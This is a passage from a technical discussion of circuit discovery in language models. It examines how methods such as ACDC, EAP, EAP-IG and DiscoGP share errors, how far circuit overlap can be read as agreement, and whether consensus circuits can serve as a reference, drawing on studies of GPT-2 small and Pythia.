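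A corrupted prompt can also add information. When Hanna and colleagues corrupted prompts for indirect object identification, GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.80 to 0.03, which leaves the two names about equally likely. On a task where the model names the country for a given capital, they swapped in another capital, and the logit difference went from 6.12 to −6.72. More than half of that change reflects a new preference for the wrong country. An edge could therefore score highly because its corrupted value promotes the wrong country, even if its clean value does little to promote the right one. Every method that patches with these prompts is vulnerable to this error.

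Some methods, such as DiscoGP, use only clean prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, includes two more such methods alongside ACDC and the EAP family: IBCircuit, which finds circuits by optimisation, and CD-T. A badly chosen corrupted prompt couldn't explain either one's agreement with ACDC.

A shared metric can hide edges too. Suppose an edge raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" by 2 each. Removing it leaves their logit difference unchanged, so any method that uses this metric will give the edge a score of zero. But the edge may be what makes a name more likely than other words. If the scores with the edge are 3 for "Mary" and 0 for "John", and all other words together have a weight of 20 in the probability calculation, the probability of "Mary" is

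$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^0 + 20} \approx 0.49$$

Without the edge it falls to $e^1/(e^1 + e^{-2} + 20) \approx 0.12$. A method that uses the KL divergence would detect this change. Two methods that use the logit difference would both score the edge at zero, so they would agree.

Pooling over token positions can make methods include the same unhelpful edges as well as omit the same useful ones. Besides the cancellation of opposite signs, Haklay and colleagues tested whether pooling favours edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 0.4 at each of ten positions totals 4, so it ranks above an edge that scores 3 at a single position. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they ranked edges once by the sum of their absolute scores over positions and once by the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when the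 ranking method stayed the same and the sample of prompts changed. The summed ranking is reasonable for a circuit that ignores positions, because ablating the first edge everywhere may have the larger effect, so the 17.5% of edges that differ aren't necessarily wrong. The ranking is misleading if researchers then interpret the first edge as performing one specific step.

The choice of sentence templates raises a similar problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Two methods that average over both groups could therefore return the same mixture of edges, even though no single prompt uses all of them. If both methods use prompts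 from only one group, they could both miss the edges that the other group needs.

Large activations are another possible source of shared error. Mechanistic Validity's *F06 — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a guide to measuring agreement between circuit discovery methods, warns that two methods may agree because both give high scores to edges that carry vectors with high norms. The guide gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible for EAP and EAP-IG, because both multiply an estimated slope by the same difference in activations. If this difference is 20 and the true slope is 0, a slope error of 0.05 produces a score of 1. An edge with a difference of 1 and a true slope of 0.5 scores 0.5, so both methods could rank the irrelevant edge higher.

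### How shared errors change the meaning of overlap

Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, of which 200 are correct, and two methods each return 140 correct edges and 60 wrong ones. If their errors are independent, meaning that one method's selections are unrelated to the other's within the correct edges and within the wrong edges, the methods would share on average $200 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 98$ correct edges and $60 \times 60/9{,}800 \approx 0.4$ wrong ones. The Jaccard overlap would be only 0.33, but nearly all the shared edges would be correct.

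If the methods instead have 50 of their wrong edges in common, their overlap rises to 0.59, but only 66% of the shared edges are correct. They may also miss the same correct edges:

| Errors | Shared correct edges | Shared wrong edges | Jaccard overlap | Shared edges that are correct | Correct edges both methods miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 99.6% | 18 |
| 50 wrong edges in common | 98 | 50 | 0.59 | 66% | 18 |
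| All omissions in common | 140 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 99.7% | 60 |
| Both of the above | 140 | 50 | 0.90 | 74% | 60 |

In every row, 70% of each circuit's edges are correct and each circuit includes 70% of the correct edges, yet the overlap between the circuits ranges from 0.33 to 0.90. Pairs of circuits with the same overlap can also differ in what proportion of their shared edges is correct. If the methods shared 140 correct edges and 8 wrong ones, their overlap would again be 0.59, but 95% of the shared edges would be correct.

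Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. Cohen's kappa is 0.48 in the first row and 0.73 in the second. In Mechanistic Validity's guide, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.7 means moderate agreement, and one above 0.7 is a sign that the circuit's boundary doesn't depend on the method. By that standard, the second pair of circuits looks more trustworthy, although a third of its shared edges are wrong.

Shared error matters even when two methods' mistakes only partly overlap. Suppose each method picks its 60 wrong edges at random from the same 300 edges that look relevant but aren't. They would share about 12 wrong edges ($60 \times 60/300$), and 89% of their shared edges would be correct. If the pool had only 100 edges, they would share about 36 wrong ones, and only 73% of their shared edges would be correct.

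### Estimating accuracy without a reference

Medicine has the same problem when a disease has no definitive test. Statisticians have worked on estimating the error rates of several imperfect tests from their results alone, and circuit researchers could treat each method as a test that labels every edge as in or out of the circuit.

Two methods don't provide enough information. They divide the edges into four groups: those that both select, those that only the first selects, those that only the second selects, and those that neither selects. Since the total is fixed, this gives three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, even if the errors are independent: the number of correct edges, the share of correct edges that each method finds, and the share of wrong edges that each method includes. Quite different situations can therefore produce the same results. In each row below, two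 methods with independent errors return 200 edges each and share 98 of them:

| Correct edges in the graph | Share of them that each method finds | Wrong edges in each circuit | Edges both methods select | Edges selected if a third, equally accurate method must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 100% | 103 | 98 | 97 |
| 200 | 70% | 60 | 98 | 69 |
| 407 | 49% | 0 | 98 | 48 |

We can't tell from the agreement between the two methods whether half of each circuit is wrong or none of it is. In all three rows, nearly every shared edge is correct, but only because the errors are independent, and we can't test that assumption with only two methods.

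Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests by using both on two populations with different rates of disease. Each population provides three numbers, making six in total. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two rates of disease. For circuits, researchers could use two tasks that need different numbers of edges, but they would have to assume that each method has the same error rates on both tasks, which seems unlikely. For example, EAP gave far less faithful circuits than EAP-IG on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but did about as well on indirect object identification.

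A third method distinguishes the three rows of the table. If errors are independent, almost all the edges that methods A and B both select are correct, so the fraction of those edges that method C also selects estimates the fraction of all correct edges that C finds. In the second row, C selects 69 of the 98 edges, or 70%. The same calculation for A and B gives 70% each, which implies 200 correct edges ($98/0.7^2$). Three methods provide seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns.

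Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general procedure for any number of observers. Applied to circuits, it would work as follows:

1. Start with a provisional answer, such as the edges that most methods select.
2. Estimate each method's error rates from this answer.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each edge is correct, giving more weight to more accurate methods.
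4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

With three methods like those in the second row, an edge that only one method selects has a 17.5% chance of being correct, while an edge that exactly two methods select has a 98.8% chance.

These probabilities depend heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose each method still returns 140 correct edges and 60 wrong ones, but A and B now have 30 of their wrong edges in common, while C's errors are unrelated. Solving the equations for independent errors gives these estimates:

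| Quantity | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edges in the graph | 200 | 261 |
| Share of A's and B's edges that are correct | 70% | 91% |
| Share of C's edges that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Share of correct edges that C finds | 70% | 54% |
| Share correct among edges that A and B select but C doesn't | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation makes A and B look better than C only because they resemble each other. It is also almost certain about a group of 59 edges, about half of which are wrong. The estimates reproduce every observed count exactly, so the researcher can't detect the problem from a poor fit. Stronger dependence is sometimes easier to spot. If A and B share 50 wrong edges, the equations give a negative error rate, which is impossible.

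This is a realistic danger if A is EAP, B is EAP-IG and C is ACDC. The first two use almost the same formula, so they may well share more errors with each other than with ACDC. An analysis that assumed independence would then favour them. But on the copying task in the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits worked far better than EAP-IG's at the same size.

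Later statistical models for diagnostic tests include terms for dependence, but these must be estimated from the same data. With three methods, estimating the basic unknowns already uses all seven numbers. Four methods provide 15 numbers for nine basic unknowns, which leaves six. But four methods form six pairs, and each pair may need one term for correct edges and another for incorrect ones, for a total of 12. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which methods are likely to share errors. Redundancy is also a problem because these models assume that each edge is simply correct or incorrect. When either of two edges is enough, whether one belongs in the circuit can depend on whether the other is already there.

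### How common shared errors are

None of the studies discussed here counts the edges that several methods get wrong together. The closest evidence comes from comparing gradient-based scores with exact patching. These comparisons can show where the gradient-based scores are wrong, but they can't detect errors that patching shares, such as missing a redundant pair. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that later components may compensate for a patched one, which makes it look less important than it is.

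Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, exact patching quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6. On a gender-bias task, in which the model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she", both gradient methods were also less faithful than exact patching for circuits of up to 500 edges. An error common to EAP and EAP-IG would produce this pattern, but their circuits could also fall short for different reasons, and Hanna and colleagues don't report which edges were responsible. The gap on indirect object identification appeared with the logit difference but not with the KL divergence, so the gradient isn't the whole explanation.

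On the other four tasks, EAP-IG was more faithful than EAP, and exact patching didn't clearly beat both. On the task of naming a word's category, EAP-IG with the KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, which neither version of exact patching matched. Hanna and colleagues caution that this circuit may have scored well because it left out heads that work against the right answer. Both gradient methods clearly fell behind exact patching on two of the six tasks, but this is weak evidence of how many individual errors they share.

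EAP can overstate or understate effects. It overstated them in the documentation-string model that Syed and colleagues tested, but in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that its scores were generally smaller than the exact effects. A correction based on one model and task may therefore make the scores worse on another.

Syed and colleagues also report that, on indirect object identification, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had EAP scores above 0.25 or below −0.25. If ACDC selected the same six, the two methods might share an error, or the hand-found circuit might be missing those edges.

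Kramár and colleagues studied larger models, Pythia with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but scored components instead of edges. They found two ways in which attribution patching, the component version of EAP, misses important components:

- Attention can saturate. A head divides its attention between tokens, and once nearly all of it is on one token, small changes have little effect. With illustrative numbers, EAP's straight-line estimate could predict that a token's attention weight will fall by 0.02 when it really falls from 0.998 to 0.12.
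- Effects along different paths can cancel. If a component raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the second effect by just 10% turns that total into 0.1.

Kramár and colleagues corrected the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly. For the second, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute scores. This recovered three badly underrated neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause.

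Integrated gradients should help with saturation, but EAP-IG may still share EAP's cancellation problem because it also adds up the effects along all paths. Exact patching avoids both problems by measuring the total effect directly. The correction for cancellation helped less when effects were averaged over prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. The improved method missed only a small minority of the important components. But Kramár and colleagues didn't count components that it wrongly rated as important, because they assumed that researchers would check the top candidates by patching. That assumption fails if someone keeps the top-scoring edges without checking them.

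EAP-IG can also make errors that EAP avoids. Wu and colleagues proved that when a metric is a sum of separate parts, EAP-IG's scores can put those parts in a different order from exact patching. For example:

| | First edge | Second edge |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the metric that it affects | $\min(x, 1)$ | $2y$ |
| Change from corrupted to clean | $x$ goes from 0 to 4, but only reaches 1 after 90% of the path | $y$ goes steadily from 0 to 1 |
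| Size of the exact patching effect | 1 | 2 |
| Size of the EAP score | $4 \times 0 = 0$ | $1 \times 2 = 2$ |
| Size of the EAP-IG score | $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ | $1 \times 2 = 2$ |

EAP-IG ranks the first edge higher because it multiplies the average slope by the total change, even though most of the change happens where the slope is zero. Wu and colleagues' alternative, conductance, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step, which gives 1 and 2, the same as exact patching. In four GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits conductance found were at least as stable as EAP-IG's across data samples and about as faithful, so ordering errors like this probably didn't hurt EAP-IG's performance much on these tasks. The proof also doesn't cover the redundant pair, whose metric isn't a sum of separate parts. A method that matched exact patching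 there would repeat its mistake.

### An experiment that would measure shared errors

Researchers could measure shared errors directly in models whose correct circuits are known, such as the tiny compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues used. They would run every method at the same circuit size and count the wrong edges that each pair of methods shares. If the errors were independent, the expected count would be the product of the two methods' wrong-edge counts divided by the number of incorrect edges in the graph. This is 0.4 in the example with 10,000 edges, so 50 shared wrong edges would be clear evidence of dependence. Repeating the test with a different corrupted prompt, metric or ablation for one of the methods would show which shared choice caused the overlap. Some of the models should include redundant routes, because patching and EAP fail together on them.

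Compiled transformers are much simpler than trained language models, so the experiment would also need a version for GPT-2 small. Researchers could take 100 edges that two methods both select, 100 that only one selects and 100 that neither selects, then measure the effect of ablating each edge in 200 settings, each with a different random set of other edges already ablated. A selected edge that never makes a difference, even with several kinds of corrupted prompt, was probably included by mistake. Running the model with and without each ablation would take 120,000 runs for each kind of prompt, a little under four times as many as ACDC. If 66% of shared edges were correct, a sample of 100 would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 66% from 99%.

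Shared omissions would be harder to count this way. In the numerical example, both methods miss the same 18 to 60 correct edges, out of more than 9,600 that neither selects. A random sample of 100 would probably contain none of them. Kramár and colleagues offer a more efficient check. It patches random subsets of the components that a method ranked low and calculates an upper limit on the largest effect the method could have missed. This check could show whether the methods have jointly missed anything large if it were applied to the edges they all leave out. The subsets would need to be big enough to include both members of a redundant pair reasonably often, but not so big that ablating them always destroys performance on the task.

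## Circuits that share few edges but perform the same task

Two methods can return circuits that share few edges even when both circuits are correct. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the model has two edges at each step, either of which is enough. A working circuit needs one edge per step, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ working circuits of ten edges. Two of them chosen at random share five edges on average, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33 (5/15), and some pairs share none.

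Researchers have to test what each circuit does to tell redundancy from error. Two studies that did this reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues argue that even the most compact circuit for a task has no indispensable parts, while Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges share a core that accounts for nearly all of their performance on the task.

### A penalty for reusing edges

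Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits on purpose. They ran DiscoGP once to get a circuit $R$, then ran it again with an extra loss term that charges for reusing edges from $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is high when edge $e$'s switch is likely to be on. The term has the same form as DiscoGP's sparsity term but counts only the edges in $R$. It enters the loss with a weight $\lambda_o$, so the penalty has weight $\lambda_s$ for a new edge and $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$ for an old one. If $\lambda_o$ were four times $\lambda_s$, one old edge would be penalized as much as five new ones, so replacing it with up to four new edges would lower the loss if the circuit performed the task equally well. An old edge that is hard to replace can still stay if removing it would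 raise the rest of the loss by more than the penalty it saves.

For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each identified the right name on 100% of prompts with every other edge set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with 18.5% for two runs without the penalty.

Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance, but it is about twice the chance level. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges ($1{,}158 \times 1{,}289 / 32{,}491$), for an overlap of 1.9%. The standard deviation of that count is about 6.5, so 96 shared edges are more than seven standard deviations above it. The gap is larger on the other tasks:

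| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap without the penalty | Overlap with the penalty | Approximate chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 100%, 100% | 18.5% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Gender agreement ("Margaret is describing herself") | 96.0%, 95.3% | 21.0% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these eyes") | 100%, 96.2% | 22.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Python documentation strings | 98.9%, 100% | 21.3% | 11.0% | 1.6% |

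*The chance values for the last three tasks assume circuits of the average size that Chen and colleagues report for 20 penalised runs.*

Across all nine task sets tested, the circuits overlap roughly 2 to 10 times as much as chance predicts. Some edges recur even when the search is penalized more for including them. The overlap is still strikingly low, with over 90% of the edges in each indirect-object circuit missing from the other.

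Chen and colleagues go further and say that both circuits are active while the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their test doesn't show this, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the model switched off. One of their results also counts against two independent mechanisms. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 93% of the second circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing. Either the second circuit depends on some of the 96 shared edges, or other edges in the remainder interfere with it. Removing only the 96 shared edges from each circuit would help separate these explanations.

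### Twenty runs and a three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues also produced 20 circuits per task with the penalty. For indirect object identification, the circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. In the earlier runs, which differed only in their seeds, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. The penalty had a similar effect in Pythia-160m, although the circuits there were only about 80% accurate.

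These circuits are more alike than they appear from their 11 common edges. Twenty random circuits of this size would be very unlikely to have even one edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real ones. The first two circuits in the series overlapped by 12.9%, so the penalty does not always produce an overlap as low as the 4.1% found in the other pair.

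With only the 11 common edges kept and the rest zero-ablated, the model still predicts the right name on more than 90% of prompts. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit therefore add less than ten percentage points of accuracy. The low overlap mainly reflects these edges, which contribute little to choosing between the two names. DiscoGP may keep them because of its other loss terms.

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 edges exhaustively for the smallest set that still worked. They found a chain of three:

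1. from the input to the first MLP block,
2. from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10,
3. from that head to the output.

The three-edge chain alone gives the correct answer on 86.7% of prompts. Deleting its edges from the circuits already found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. With all three edges excluded from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit above 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that these three edges are not the indispensable core they appear to be. The first comes from removing them from the full model. Removing any one edge leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two or all three lowers it to between 31% and 32%. Because the edges form a chain, removing one already stops the signal from passing along it. The damage from a second removal must therefore involve other routes that use the remaining edges.

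Their second reason is that circuits without any of the three edges work well if the task is split by template. In one template, the repeated name comes second ("Jason and Dustin found a necklace… Dustin gave it to"). In the other, it comes first ("Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to"). However, each half is an easier task because the answer is always the first name in one template and always the second name in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. Running each circuit on the other template would show whether it does this. Until then, the split results are weak evidence that the original task can be done without the three edges.

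The chain may not reflect how the full model solves the task either. An attention head's query and key inputs determine where it attends, and its value input determines what it passes on. The chain supplies only the value input, so the head has nothing to distinguish one position from another and should attend evenly to the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues, who traced the hand-found circuit, identified this head as one that normally lowers the model's score for the name it attends to. With even attention, it would lower the score of the repeated name twice as much, leaving the right name ahead. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by inspecting the head's attention and output. If it is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, while the full model uses heads that find and copy the right one.

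### What the non-uniqueness theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a task should have several circuits with little overlap. It treats each edge as adding a fixed contribution $J_e(x)$ to the model's output scores on prompt $x$. Suppose two edge sets $A$ and $B$ overlap little but have nearly equal totals on every prompt:

$$\left\| \sum_{e \in A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e \in B} J_e(x) \right\|_\infty \le \delta$$

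If the full model's top answer leads by at least $\gamma$, and each circuit changes every score by at most $\delta < \gamma/2$, both circuits give the same top answer as the full model. For example, if the lead is 3, changing each score by less than 1.5 can't put another answer on top.

The conclusion follows, but the theorem assumes nearly everything of interest, including that a matching pair of circuits exists and that each circuit is close to the full model. Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to try to show that such a pair exists. They divide the possible outputs into small bins, so if there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall in the same bin. A further numerical condition ensures that some pair in a bin has low overlap.

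In GPT-2 small, the proof's guarantee fails for a dataset of 80 prompts, which is an ordinary size. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP block, which gives 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Tracking the scores of two names on 80 prompts requires 160 numbers, and the proof allows at least two bins for each, so its bound is at least $2^{160}$ bins, more than the number of circuits. The experiments use a graph with far more edges, which might allow a better bound.

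Even a successful count would show only that two circuits match each other, which could happen because both fail in the same way. The assumption that contributions add up also excludes interactions such as those involving backup heads. The theorem shows that non-uniqueness is consistent with a simplified model of a transformer, but evidence for it in real models has to come from experiments.

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a search in small networks trained on Boolean functions. The search found several circuits with zero error in the same network and several valid interpretations of the same circuit, and the number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. Because the search was exhaustive, this evidence of non-uniqueness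 doesn't depend on any particular discovery method. But the networks weren't transformers, and their circuits weren't sets of edges between heads and MLP blocks.

### Circuits for rare and common words

The Pythia study approached the question from the other side. ACDC had returned different circuits for copying rare and common words, and Bayat Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether the model really copied these words in different ways. They ran each circuit on prompts from the other word-frequency conditions:

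| Model | Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | Accuracy on the other conditions | Share of the circuit's accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 86% | 14% |

Circuits lose only one to three percentage points on average when tested on another condition, not much more than on new prompts from their own condition. But in Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words get 92.1% of prompts with more common words right, while circuits found with more common words get only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

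The edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions performed well below the full circuit on their own, especially in Pythia-1.4b. Including every edge selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of that gap in every model above 70 million parameters. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 87%, compared with 88% for the full circuit. The result also held on subject–verb agreement, where the edges selected in at least three conditions, numbering 28 to 367, recovered 99.6–103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average, while those common to all five did much worse.

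The core also fits what researchers know about copying. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the word to be copied have edges in the strict five-condition core. Heads that attend to the preceding token are overrepresented there in every model.

A related test is harder to interpret than the transfer of whole circuits in the table. Bayat Makou and colleagues added each condition's remaining edges to the strict core and measured the improvement. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the same condition and 73.3 points on the others. They describe the added edges as specific to one condition, but these probably included edges that three or four conditions share, which would be expected to help across conditions. This is likely because the 75.6-point gain is the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere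 that single-condition edges contribute almost nothing.

### Swapping internal states

Even if two different circuits transfer well, the full model could still handle rare and common words differently, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it with an interchange intervention. They ran the model on two prompts from different frequency bands and, at one layer, replaced the first run's residual stream at the final position with the second run's. If the model then predicts the second prompt's target, the swapped state carried the information needed for that prediction.

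In the four larger models, swaps at the most effective layer transferred the answer at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the answer, so the method wasn't producing high scores everywhere.

However, the most effective layer was near the end of the model, for example layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then, the final position may already hold a nearly finished answer. Swapping it would transfer the answer even if earlier layers had found rare and common words in different ways. The test is therefore good evidence that the model represents the result in the same format for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it computes the result in the same way.

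### A control with two real mechanisms

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built models that had one. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which each prompt began with one of two cues. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

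Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. These ablations, done before ACDC was run, confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts of the model.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. They reached 57.7% accuracy on the other rule's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are cleanly separated.

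The control's two rules give different answers to the same words, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. The control doesn't cover different mechanisms that both solve the whole task, which would pass a transfer test. For example, a circuit that counts names and one that tracks which name is repeated could both complete every indirect-object prompt. Transfer shows that circuits agree functionally on the prompts tested, but showing that they perform the same steps takes further work.

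### Evaluating whole components

The way researchers run a circuit can also hide differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level evaluation, where only the selected edges carry clean values, with what they call source-level evaluation, where a component with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all its outgoing edges.

The second rule can add many edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so selecting one restores the other 408. If one method selects an edge from that head to layer 3 and another selects an edge from it to layer 9, the two circuits share no edge from that head. Under source-level evaluation, their edges from that head become identical, and both circuits benefit from hundreds of edges that neither method selected.

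For the strict five-condition core in the Pythia models, accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% with edge-level evaluation and from 51% to 99% with source-level evaluation. The difference was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a set of edges that barely performs the task look like a nearly complete circuit for it. It can also make two such sets appear to agree in function when the agreement comes from edges that neither contains.

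Chen and colleagues' two penalised circuits for the indirect-object task share 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their components. For documentation strings, the figures are 11.0% and 93.0%. The high component overlap is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears, because these circuits include most of the model's components. The indirect-object circuits contain 68% and 73% of all components, so random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

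Conversely, two circuits that share a component may not use it in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same name-mover head can carry quite different internal signals for different sentence templates.

### When overlap and faithfulness diverge

Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap between circuits predicts function by running the GPT-2 small circuit for each of nine tasks on the other eight. Across all pairs, a circuit's faithfulness on the other task correlated with component overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83.

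Those correlations depend heavily on pairs with very low or very high overlap, since circuits with almost nothing in common usually fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually succeed. Between these extremes, overlap is a much weaker guide to whether a circuit will work on the other task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task. No symmetric measure of overlap could predict both numbers. The circuits for two versions of the Greater-Than task had a similar component overlap of 0.64, but they transferred well in both directions.

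One reason is that Jaccard overlap weights every edge equally. Two circuits could share 95% of their edges but differ in whether they include the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is often needed for high faithfulness. They could also share only 5% of their edges, including all the most important ones. Hanna and colleagues suggest a measure that weights edges by importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits. In their conference poster, they leave open which similarity measure, if any, is best.

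Hanna and colleagues also argue that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique, since it would have to include everything the model uses. Chen and colleagues find many circuits that they call complete, but they mean only that the edges outside the circuit can't perform the task. A circuit can meet this standard while omitting an entire alternative route, as long as it includes a few critical edges that the route depends on. Hanna and colleagues have in mind a stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model must still behave alike when the same parts of both are ablated. A circuit that omits a backup route should fail this test once the main route is ablated.

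### Whether the two conclusions conflict

The two studies used different models, methods and definitions of a core:

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small | Copying in five Pythia models |
| Method | DiscoGP with an overlap penalty | ACDC |
| What changes between circuits | The seed and the charge for reused edges | The words in the prompts |
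| Ablation | Zero | Resample |
| Rule for the core | In all 20 circuits | In at least three of five conditions |
| Performance of the core | Over 90% accuracy from 11 edges | At least 99% of the accuracy gap closed, above 70 million parameters |

A core can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. If five runs in the ten-step example each choose at random between the two interchangeable edges at every step, exactly one edge at each step must appear in at least three runs. The three-of-five core therefore always contains ten edges that perform the task, although the model could do without any of them. The strict core, made up of edges common to all five runs, would contain less than one edge on average. Redundancy alone would produce the same pattern as in Pythia-1.4b, where the three-of-five core works and the strict core mostly doesn't.

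The Pythia circuits share more edges than coin flips would produce. In Pythia-1.4b, 27% of a circuit's edges appear in all five conditions, compared with about 6% in the coin-flip example. Some of this overlap may come from ACDC's fixed visiting order, and the rest presumably comes from edges with large effects.

Applying the same rule to both studies seems almost to reverse the contrast between them. The strict intersection of Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 circuits, 11 edges that survived an explicit penalty, gets over 90% of prompts right, while the strict core in Pythia-1.4b keeps 14% of its circuit's accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half the indirect-object prompts right and almost none of the copying prompts. But with so few edges performing this well, it is hard to argue that the GPT-2 circuits lack a common core.

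The choice of ablation also changes what a circuit must do, because only zero ablation makes it work entirely alone. When Bayat Makou and colleagues retested their circuits with zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance, so those circuits would fail the standard Chen and colleagues use. Conversely, training a mask under zero ablation may produce a circuit that works alone but plays little part in the intact model. The three-edge chain may be an example.

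Researchers still dispute whether the model itself has several independent routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results directly support two more limited claims, that ACDC is unstable and that small working circuits aren't unique. They consider independent routes possible but unproven, and say that testing for them would require ablating several circuits. Chen and colleagues' complement test is a partial version of this. Removing one circuit reduced the model to chance performance, which suggests that the circuits depend on common edges.

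A more direct experiment would exclude the three-of-five core from the search in a Pythia model and look for another circuit that copies equally well under the same resample ablation. If searches with many seeds and visiting orders found none, the model would probably rely on the core. If they found one, researchers could ablate each circuit in the full model while leaving the other intact, taking care with any edges they share. If copying survived either ablation alone but failed when both circuits were ablated, that would be good evidence that the model has two routes for copying.

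## Whether a consensus circuit can replace a reference

A consensus circuit consists of the edges that several methods or several runs select. Researchers can build one for any task without tracing anything by hand, so it is an obvious candidate to replace a missing reference. But a consensus could be very stable without being accurate enough to score other methods against.

### Intersections and majority votes

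The strictest rule keeps only the edges that every run selects. A majority vote keeps those that more than half of the runs select. If runs are independent and each selects an edge with the frequency in the first column, the rules keep that edge with these probabilities:

| Frequency in single runs | All 3 runs | At least 2 of 3 | All 10 runs | At least 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 99% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
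| 80% | 51% | 90% | 11% | 97% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 10% | Under 0.001% | 0.6% |

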